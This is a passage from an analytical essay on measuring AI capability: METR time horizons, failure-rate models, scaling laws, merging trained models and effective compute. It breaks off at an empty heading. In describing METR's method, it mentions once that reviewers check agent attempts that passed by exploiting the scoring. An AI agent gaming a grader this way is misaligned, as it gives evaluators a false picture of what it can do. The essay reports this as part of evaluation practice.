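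Bostrom expected collective intelligence to do best on problems that split into parts which members can work on in parallel and check separately. Kim and colleagues' results on finance and Minecraft fit this well. Bostrom also argued that, in practice, neither faster minds nor more of them could directly solve some problems, which would need a mind of higher quality. He doubted, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could produce a novel equal to Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

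But the distinction between number and quality is not sharp. Bostrom noted that a group whose members become more closely integrated may eventually become a single mind. The chip-programming teams were a modest step in that direction, because their members kept building on one another's programs. The more a new member changes what the others do, the less sense it makes to ask how much capability that member added.

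## Chaining tasks end to end

Tasks can be joined end to end like rods, and the times they take add up. A programmer who needs an hour to find a fault in a program and another hour to repair it needs two hours for the whole job. The time skilled people need for a task may therefore be an extensive attribute, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses it to rate them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but whether the model with the longer horizon is twice as capable depends on how models' success rates change as tasks get longer.

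### Adding hours of work

Doing tasks in sequence meets most of the conditions that joining rods meets. Adding a task lengthens the job, grouping the tasks differently doesn't change the total, and any one-hour task can replace another without changing it either. But the order can matter, since a fault has to be found before it can be repaired. Two tasks may also share their preparation. Someone who has spent an hour learning how a program works doesn't have to learn it again for the next repair, so the two repairs together take less than the sum of their separate times. This saving can be large. METR's engineers finished tasks in METR's code about ten times as fast as outside contractors did.

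Task times may also not add up because of how METR averages them. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which for two people is the square root of the product of their times. Suppose one person needs one hour for task A and four for task B, and another needs four hours for A and one for B. Each task has a geometric mean of two hours, for a total of four, but each person needs five hours to do both.

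METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times rather than as one long task, because many people could work on them at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what came before. METR therefore doesn't build its long tasks by joining short ones, and whether a two-hour task is as hard for an AI system as two one-hour tasks in a row is an empirical question.

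### From human timings to a horizon

METR estimates a horizon in four steps.

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity do each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They have about five years of experience on average. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own tests of the task.
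2. The model, running as an agent, attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. Reviewers then look for attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success on a task of human length t.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

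The chance of success is one half when the task length t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and h is two hours, the model succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

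The estimate also depends on tasks far from the 50% point. If we count every short task Claude Opus 4.6 failed as a pass, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A model can therefore get a shorter horizon even if it does better on some tasks and worse on none.

### The current estimates

METR released its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It has 228 tasks, up from 170 in the version Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. On the new suite, METR estimated 50% horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes (about 12 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6.

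The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if the figure for Opus 4.5 were exact, the ratio between the two horizons could be anything from 1.1 to 13.5.

One reason is a shortage of long tasks with measured times. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more when METR (2026) introduced it, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in the human times could shorten the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% and made little difference to the other models'. Opus 4.6's horizon would then be about 1.5 times Opus 4.5's, instead of 2.45 times.

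An error that affects all tasks alike does less harm. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, and the ratios between horizons would stay the same, just as they do when we switch from inches to centimetres. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But an error that grew with task length would distort the ratios. For example, if more skilled professionals did the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

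METR has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. METR added tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgment. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on that kind of task, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

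### A chain of independent steps

The simplest model of a long task is a chain in which one failed step ruins the result. If a system completes one part with chance p and the next, independently, with chance q, it completes both with chance pq. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so −ln p adds when tasks are joined. Each added step makes success less likely, whereas repeated attempts with a perfect checker make it more likely, because the chances of failure multiply instead.

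Suppose also that every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure. Then −ln p grows in proportion to length, and a system with a 50% horizon of h succeeds on a task of length t with chance

p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

In this model, h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. A task of length h has a 50% chance of success, one of length 2h has 25%, and one of length 3h has 12.5%.

A ratio of horizons now has a definite meaning. If system A has twice the horizon of system B, then A completes any two tasks of equal length in sequence as reliably as B completes the first alone. Similarly, a rod twice as long as another reaches as far as two copies of the shorter rod joined end to end.

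Applied to METR's estimates, the model gives these chances of success:

| Length of task | Claude Opus 4.5 (h = 293 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.6 (h = 719 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 63% |
| 40 hours | 0.3% | 10% |

The ratio of the horizons is 2.45, and −ln p is 2.45 times as large for Opus 4.5 in every row, but the practical difference varies a great deal with the length of the job. The success rate improves by only about seven percentage points on one-hour jobs, nearly doubles on eight-hour jobs, and rises about thirtyfold, from almost nothing, on forty-hour jobs.

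For the same reason, a small gain in reliability per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a system can do. A system that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues therefore argued in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) that slowing progress on short tasks can hide rapid progress on long ones.

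Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the model also predicts that every system's 80% horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's early estimates. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
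| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |

Kwa and colleagues similarly found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. Measured success therefore falls more gradually with task length than it would under a constant failure rate. Given their 50% horizons, systems fail more often than expected on short tasks and succeed more often than expected on long ones.

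### The half-life and its critics

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that a constant failure rate could explain METR's first results. He found that an exponential curve, which has one adjustable parameter, fitted the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, which has two. He considered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise in the estimates. He also used the model to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't be relied on to do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both days' work.

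People did not fit the pattern. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the data combined people of different ability, which would slow the decline even if each person had a constant failure rate.

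The addition rule can still hold when an agent corrects its mistakes. If the agent repairs nine out of ten mistakes wherever they occur, its failure rate falls to a tenth and its horizon grows tenfold, but −ln p still adds. The rule fails when the risk of a mistake, or the chance of repairing it, depends on how much work came before.

Later analyses allowed for this with a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is exp(−(t/s)^κ) and s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and appears to fall as a task goes on if κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* recounts this work (Zhao, 2026). In 2026, Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models at the time. The ratios in the table imply similar values for models, 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.67 for GPT-5. Ord then withdrew his hypothesis, concluding that agents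 "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their failure rates fall as a task proceeds.

Zhao shows that this does not follow from the curves. Ord had already noted in a footnote to his original paper that tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and half an hour on hard ones, and that half of the tasks at every length are easy. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds 84% of the time on the easy ones and 25% on the hard ones, for an average of 55%. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds 71% of the time on the easy ones and 6% on the hard ones, for an average of 38%. A constant failure rate across the whole suite would give only 30%, the square of 55%. The failure rate is constant within every task, but it seems to fall with length because the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly easy ones.

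Repeated runs help to distinguish these explanations. If each task has its own constant failure rate per unit of length, and one run succeeds with probability p, then two independent runs both succeed with probability p². This is also the probability that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same failure rate. The share of tasks on which both runs succeed should therefore equal the share of tasks twice as long on which one run succeeds, whatever the mix of failure rates, as long as that mix is the same at every length.

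Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found that, for the leading models, succeeding at two tasks of a given length was typically about as likely as succeeding at one task only 1.4 times as long. Under the test's assumptions, doubling a task's length therefore more than doubles −ln p. An agent that completes a task 80% of the time would complete one twice as long about 43% of the time, compared with 64% if the failure rate were constant.

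The evidence for this result depends on which tasks are included. On the full suite, the 95% intervals for nine of ten leading models excluded a constant rate. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the intervals for all ten included it. Even if the result is correct, it could arise because agents become more likely to fail as they work through a task, or because longer tasks are harder from the beginning. These explanations cannot be distinguished using only records of whether an agent eventually finished.

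### When a long task is harder than its parts

Zhao used chains of arithmetic to test directly whether a long task behaves like shorter tasks in a row. Each problem gave a model a starting number and two lists. At every step, the model had to multiply the current number by an entry from one list and then add an entry from the other. A 48-step problem began with the same 24 steps as its 24-step version, so the model should do equally well on those steps in both.

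In the first experiment, the model got the same steps right less often when the problem was longer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before answering, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the problem stopped there, and in 573 of 800 (72%) when the problem went on to step 48. Three further experiments had the same outcome, including one with gpt-oss-20b, a model from another company, on problems of 48 and 96 steps.

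A model with an 87% chance of solving a 24-step problem would solve two separate ones 76% of the time. But Zhao's figures imply that the model got every step of the 48-step chain right in at most 22% of runs. If p is the chance of getting every step right, −ln p grows much faster than the number of steps on this task.

Part of the difficulty came from the length of the input. Lengthening the list while asking for only the first 24 results accounted for most of the lost accuracy on those steps in Qwen3-8B, though it added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads), and about half in gpt-oss-20b. Accuracy also fell when no step depended on an earlier answer. When Zhao replaced the chain with separate sums, doubling their number lowered accuracy on the first 24 by 3.6 points.

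The model could do the later steps on their own. When Zhao gave it the correct result of step 24 and presented steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, its error rates fell to those of a short problem. An agent could therefore get much closer to the addition rule if something checked its intermediate results and let it start afresh from each one. But these experiments used two open models on one kind of arithmetic, and real software tasks of different lengths may not share the same opening steps.

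Sinha, Arun and colleagues examined how a model's mistakes affect its later steps. They gave models the plan and all the facts for a simple task, so that only the execution could go wrong. At each turn, a model looked up values in a list and added them to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even for models that were almost perfect on a single turn. When the researchers planted more errors in the record of earlier turns, models made more new mistakes. Larger models were affected too, but models that reasoned at length before answering largely avoided the problem.

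In a strict chain, the first mistake ruins the result, so nothing that happens afterward matters. On most real tasks an agent can still recover, but if one error makes others more likely, the agent becomes less reliable when it most needs to be reliable. Two one-hour tasks with a fresh start in between would not carry the first hour's errors into the second.

### Human time as a unit

Even if everyone agreed on METR's estimates, there would still be a dispute over whether horizons or their logarithms are the better scale. METR's curve can also take the form

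ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

This is an item response model in which ability is the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty is the logarithm of human time. Because every AI model attempts the same suite, its total score nearly determines its horizon. A gain of six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in scores becomes exponential growth in horizons. One could therefore regard the horizon as an exponentiated test score.

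The calculation does not create this relationship on its own. Human time could have been useless for predicting which tasks AI systems complete, and it isn't. But the exponential may come from people rather than from AI. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for that person:

time = constant × 10^(difficulty − ability)

Someone who knows the multiplication tables can answer a question from them in a second, but might need two working weeks with textbooks to answer a question from a graduate mathematics exam. The second question takes 288,000 times as long, but few people would call it that many times harder. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions support a logarithmic relation between time and difficulty. Their times spread out evenly on a logarithmic scale, and more able people are faster by a roughly constant factor. If this relation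 holds, exponential growth in time horizons means steady growth in ability.

Treating horizons as amounts of capability also has an odd consequence. The horizon grew by 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, so that one update would count as a greater advance than all earlier progress in AI, which had brought the horizon to 293 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the update was an advance of 1.3 doublings.

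Supporters of time as the natural unit can reply that intuition is a poor judge of scales. Sound intensities add, even though people hear loudness roughly in proportion to the logarithm of intensity. Time also has a true zero, and employers pay for labour by the hour. Ord valued time as a common measure for comparing very different tasks.

The constant-failure model adds a practical reason to compare horizons rather than their logarithms. The number of checks a long job needs depends directly on the horizon. Suppose someone divides a forty-hour job into pieces short enough for the AI to have an 80% chance of completing each one, and checks each result. Opus 4.5 would need about 25 pieces and Opus 4.6 about 10, so the number of checks falls by the same factor of 2.45 by which the horizon grew.

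The two formulas describe the same curve, so how well they fit the data cannot settle the dispute. The choice between measuring length in inches and in dinches was similar, and it depended on which way of joining rods mattered. Chaining tasks favours time over its logarithm, because the times of chained tasks add and their logarithms do not. But that argument also requires −ln p to add, and in Zhao's experiments it did not, even on simple arithmetic.

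Even on METR's own tasks, equal numbers of doublings in time horizon do not represent equal advances. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

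Horizons also depend on the kind of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the METR-scale estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap was widening, with OpenAI's internal horizon growing much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend. A model whose horizon has doubled on METR's tasks may therefore have gained much less on other work, whereas a constant ratio would have preserved the doubling.

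## Adding compute

Human hours can be added, even though succeeding at each part of a long task doesn't guarantee succeeding at the whole. Compute can also be added, and it has a true zero, which is no computation, so "twice the compute" is as definite as "twice as long". Models trained with more compute usually perform better, so capability might be measurable on the same scale. That depends on how performance grows with compute, and on whether adding compute can join two AI systems.

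### What a doubling gains

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and their loss measures how badly they do it. When researchers train a series of models by one method, with a good balance of model size and data at each budget, the loss closely follows a scaling law:

L(C) = L₀ + aC^(−α)

Here C is the training compute, and a and α are fitted constants. L₀ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, aC^(−α), is the reducible loss.

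Doubling the compute C multiplies the reducible loss by 2^(−α). If α is 0.05, each doubling cuts the reducible loss by about 3.4%, so halving it takes twenty doublings, or about a million times the compute.

The exponent varies with the data and the method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured 0.093 for small Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and they cite an earlier study that found 0.154. With these exponents, doubling the compute removes 6% or 10% of the reducible loss, respectively, and halving that loss takes about 1,700 or 90 times the compute.

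If a model's score is minus the logarithm of its reducible loss, each doubling of compute raises the score by the same amount, α ln 2. Going from 10²⁰ to 2 × 10²⁰ operations raises it as much as going from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵, although the second step adds 100,000 times as much compute. Any continuous score that rises by the same amount whenever compute grows by the same factor is a logarithm of compute, apart from the choice of unit and zero.

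Logarithmic returns do not rule out an additive scale. Suppose a model's score is ln C, where C is its training compute, and two budgets would produce models that score x and y. One run with both budgets would score ln(eˣ + eʸ). This rule is continuous and associative, and raising either score raises the result, so by Aczél's theorem some rescaling of the scores turns the rule into addition. That rescaling is eˣ, which converts a score back into compute. Decibels work the same way. However, this rule combines budgets before they are spent, whereas joining systems means combining models that already exist.

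### Intelligence as a logarithm of resources

In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. He named the main resources as training compute, data and inference compute (the compute used to run a finished model).

Taken literally, the formula makes "twice as intelligent" depend on the currency. If a model's resources cost $100 million, the base-10 logarithm is 8, and a model with a logarithm of 16 would cost $10¹⁶. In cents, the first model's logarithm is 10, and a model with a logarithm of 20 would cost 10²⁰ cents, or $10¹⁸. The answers differ by a factor of a hundred. Changing the unit of resources adds a constant to every logarithm, so ratios of logarithms aren't meaningful. Counting operations instead of money doesn't fully solve this, because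 a multiplication followed by an addition can count as one operation or two.

Differences on a logarithmic scale keep their meaning when the currency changes. Going from $1 million to $10 million is the same step as going from $10 million to $100 million in any currency. Altman's formula therefore requires an interval scale of intelligence, as does the third observation, which refers to "linearly increasing intelligence". The formula is a discovery rather than a definition only if someone can tell that two steps in intelligence are equal without looking at the resources.

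Scaling laws don't show that adding compute adds capability the way joining rods adds length. Each doubling of compute lowers the logarithm of the reducible loss by the same amount, but it lowers the loss itself by less than the previous doubling did. With an exponent of 0.05, the first doubling removes 3.4% of the original reducible loss and the tenth removes 2.5%. The laws give no reason to treat either quantity as the measure of intelligence.

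An index built from benchmarks comes closer. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, draws capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. It suggests measuring capability with either the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, or the logarithm of METR's time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the index, which uses no information about compute, so a straight line would be a real finding about that index.

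How much capability a doubling of compute adds also depends on the scale used to measure it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the exponential of the same index as capability, and takes Epoch's estimates to imply that 1% more compute raises capability by about 6.5%. On these figures, doubling compute adds 4.5 points to the index and multiplies its exponential by about 90. Someone who measures intelligence by the index will agree with Altman, while someone who uses its exponential will conclude that intelligence grows as a high power of compute.

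Such summary scores may also partly reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that common statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark results produce a dominant factor that looks like a proxy for size. A statistical model that treated size as an influence on abilities, not as an ability itself, fitted the results better and had no such factor. A benchmark index may therefore relate neatly to resources partly because it reflects size.

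Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. The same spending therefore buys more intelligence a year later, so the logarithmic relation in his first observation can only hold among models built and run with similar methods.

### Joining two finished models

Nobody has found an operation that joins two models, each trained with compute C, into the model that a single run of 2C would have produced. Adding compute would join systems only if such an operation existed. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each starting from the weights the previous step left, so the second half of a long run builds on the first. Two short runs both start at the beginning and learn many of the same things.

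In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) came close to testing this directly. They spent half of a training budget on one model, made eight copies of it, and used the other half to train the copies separately on different parts of the data. They then averaged the copies' predictions, giving more weight to copies that had predicted the preceding text well. The table gives the results for models of 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

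| Use of the same training budget | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| One model throughout | 16.3 |
| Eight copies, data divided at random | 18.9 |
| Eight copies, data divided by subject | 14.6 |

Eight models trained with equal shares of the compute did worse than a single run when the data was divided randomly, but better when it was divided by subject. The random division is the fairest analogue of joining equal rods, and Li and colleagues suspect that its models made correlated errors. Dividing by subject has the drawback that each prediction requires running up to eight models. Averaging the models' weights worked only after enough shared training. Without any shared training, averaging gave perplexities in the thousands, even though all the models had started from the same random weights.

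Later methods put the specialists inside one network with a router, a component that decides which specialists handle each piece of text. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) does this, then trains the combined network jointly on all the data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this joint training in *FlexOlmo*. They froze a model trained on a trillion tokens of public text and trained each specialist alongside it on another 50 billion tokens. With specialists in mathematics, programming and educational text, the combined network scored 47.8 on average across 24 tasks. A network trained jointly with the same compute scored 46.3, and one with twice the compute and all the data scored 51.5.

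At equal compute, joining separate runs matched a joint run. But the runs were separate for only a small part of the training, and the result depended on training every specialist with the same frozen model. When Shi and colleagues trained the specialists without it, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8 (neither version had final router tuning). A specialist's own score was also a poor guide to how much it added to the combined model. The programming specialist averaged 27.5 alone, compared with the public model's 36.9, because it had lost much of its general ability.

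Kumaresan (2026) got similar results with small models in *KALAVAI*. Three specialists trained from a shared starting point and joined by a trained router reached a loss of 2.218, while one model trained on all their data reached 2.229. The joined version needs three times the compute to run. The specialists' divergence is their average percentage improvement on their own subjects since the shared start. Across six experiments, the percentage gain over the best specialist was about 0.82 times the divergence, minus 2.72, so joining specialists gains nothing below a divergence of about 3.3%. Six experiments are few for a formula, but they suggest that the compute spent on the specialists does not determine what joining them achieves.

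### Pooling compute during training

Separate machines can pool their compute if they exchange results during training. In ordinary large runs, the machines combine their results at every step. The DiLoCo method reduces this communication by letting several copies of a model train separately for a while, averaging their changes, and sending the updated model back to all of them.

Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, compared the two methods using the same model size and amount of data. The copies synchronised every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was.

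| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Dividing the work among copies of a model raises the loss less as models grow, and with two copies the increase disappears. But doubling compute may lower the reducible loss by only a few percent, so making up even a 1% difference in loss can take a lot of compute.

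More recent systems connect machines even more loosely. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports performance comparable to ordinary training when groups of machines do not wait for one another. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone could help train over the internet, and finds it broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size.

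Compute therefore still mostly adds up when the machines are far apart. But these methods combine compute before it has produced a finished model. They merge the copies every few dozen steps, and no copy becomes a finished model whose capability could be compared with that of the result.

### Equal models with equal extra compute

Monotonicity requires two equally capable models to remain equal when both get the same extra compute. A simple calculation suggests they would not. Suppose an efficient method reaches a given loss with 1 unit of compute and a wasteful method reaches the same loss with 8. If each gets 8 more units, the efficient method has nine times its original compute and the wasteful one has twice. With a scaling exponent of 0.05 for both, the reducible loss falls by 10.4% for the efficient method and 3.4% for the wasteful one.

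Multiplying both budgets by the same factor keeps the two methods equal only if their scaling laws have the same exponent. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. If both models start at the first level, and multiplying both budgets by the same factor brings the Transformer to the second, the LSTM would need about 3.7 times its new budget to reach the second level too.

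These models were very small, with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. Reversing four improvements made to Transformers since 2017 raised the compute needed but left the exponent almost the same, so not every change of method alters the exponent.

Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo with two copies of the model had a slightly higher loss than ordinary training at 1.3 billion parameters and a slightly lower one at 2.4 billion. Epoch AI also points to a 2025 study in which better recipes for reinforcement learning changed the slope of the training curves.

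Models also differ in how much they gain from extra inference compute, which they can use to reason for longer, try again or continue a working session. Suppose one model always solves half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest, while a second has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both score 50% with one attempt. With two attempts and a checker that always identifies a correct answer, the second model's score rises to 75% while the first's stays at 50%.

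In experiments on repeated attempts, the benefit of extra inference compute depended on the model. Base models did worse than their trained versions at low inference compute but better at high inference compute. Voting among many answers helped models that reasoned before answering more than it helped models that didn't.

Training can also change how well a model uses extra inference compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes new methods that improve a model's capabilities after training by using more compute to run it. Epoch AI collected an estimate for early reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. Switching to these models improved results on benchmarks such as GPQA and MATH about as much as using ten times the training compute. A model without that training would probably gain less from the same number of extra operations.

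### The compute a reference method would need

Compute can still serve as a ruler, as copies of a small rod can. A researcher can choose one training method as the reference and use it to train models with one unit of compute, two units, three units and so on. To measure any other model, the researcher finds the reference model that performs equally well and notes how much compute was used to train it. Researchers call this amount the other model's effective compute.

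If a model's reducible loss is r, and a and α are the constants in the reference method's scaling law, then

effective compute = (a/r)^(1/α)

The compute-equivalent gain is the compute a reference model would need to match a model's performance, divided by the compute used to train that model. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that performs as well as a reference model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ has a gain of 3.

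Ratios of effective compute have a definite meaning. If one model has twice the effective compute of a second, the reference method needs twice as many operations to match the first as to match the second. Establishing this doesn't require joining the two models, because only the reference method's operations are joined. The models only have to be comparable with the reference series on the chosen test.

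However, the formula magnifies measurement errors. With an exponent of 0.05, it raises a/r to the twentieth power, so a 1% error in the reducible loss, r, changes effective compute by about 20%. Researchers must also estimate L₀ to calculate r.

Effective compute combines growth in hardware with improvements in method. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and efficiency has improved two- to sixfold a year. Multiplying these gives growth in effective compute of 10 to 30 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes capability depend on the same product in a model of AI research, but notes that this is valid only if better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. *The Closing Window* (2026) observes that regulators have to lower a legal threshold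 set in operations as methods improve.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the idea to inference and distinguishes efficiency from capability. Efficiency is research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Tadepalli objects to models that merge the two, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than a leading researcher.

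In Tadepalli's model, research needs both the tasks AI can do and the tasks left to people, so the tasks left to people limit total output. If AI can do a share s of the tasks, unlimited effective compute can raise research output to at most (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what people would produce alone, where σ measures how easily one task substitutes for another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, the limit is about 6 times when AI can do half of the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%. The Archimedean condition therefore fails, because no amount of compute at one level of capability can match a sufficiently higher level. Within a single task, however, Tadepalli treats better work and more work as interchangeable.

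### How the reference changes the answer

Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated about threefold a year, a figure many later analyses use. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, instead tracks the models that reach each capability level with the least training compute so far.

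| Source | Yearly reduction in compute for equal performance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | Initial training on text |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times | Mostly initial training, judged by a benchmark index |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | Catching up to a level already reached |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) | Best guess for all training |
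| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Initial training compared with LSTMs, 2012 to 2023 |
| Tadepalli | 2.5 times | Pooled estimate, mainly for inference |

Some of the spread is noise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that extrapolating from that pair would imply that training efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year.

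The choice of starting point also affects the estimate. A reader of the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both had a reputation for using a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models that matched them with less compute looked like enormous improvements in efficiency.

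Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output, causes another problem. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. This reduction of more than thirtyfold depends on already having the larger model, and spending the original's full compute on distillation would not produce a model thirty times further along the reference series. With distillation, then, needing less compute for the same performance is no longer equivalent to getting more performance from the same compute.

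The gains from separate improvements in method also do not combine by a simple rule. If they multiplied, their logarithms would add as the lengths of joined rods do. Gundlach and colleagues tested a set of changes one at a time and multiplied the gains to get 21.7, but the same changes made together gave a gain of only 7.9.

The choice of reference matters most when scaling laws have different exponents. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the gain stays at about 2 throughout the series, so the method makes no progress. Measured against LSTMs, the gain grows by about 63% a year. The models are the same in both cases, and the apparent progress comes from using more compute on a method that scales better than the LSTM.

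When two reference methods have the same exponent, switching between them multiplies every model's effective compute by the same constant, like converting inches to centimetres. When the exponents differ, switching raises effective compute to a power, like converting inches to dinches. Gundlach and colleagues use a trend in which training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 63% yearly gain means that effective compute in LSTM units grows as roughly the 1.35th power of effective compute in Transformer units. A model with twice another's effective compute in Transformer units then has about 2.5 times as much in LSTM units.

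## Scales built without concatenation

Effective compute assigns numbers to models without joining them, because its unit comes from arithmetic operations, which can be added. Many physical attributes are also measured without being joined. Temperature, for example, has a ratio scale, even though joining two hot objects doesn't make one that is twice as hot. Physicists and psychologists argued for decades over whether an attribute needs its own joining operation before anyone can measure it. Their debate produced theories that can be used to test AI scales said to do more than rank models.

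### Campbell's two laws

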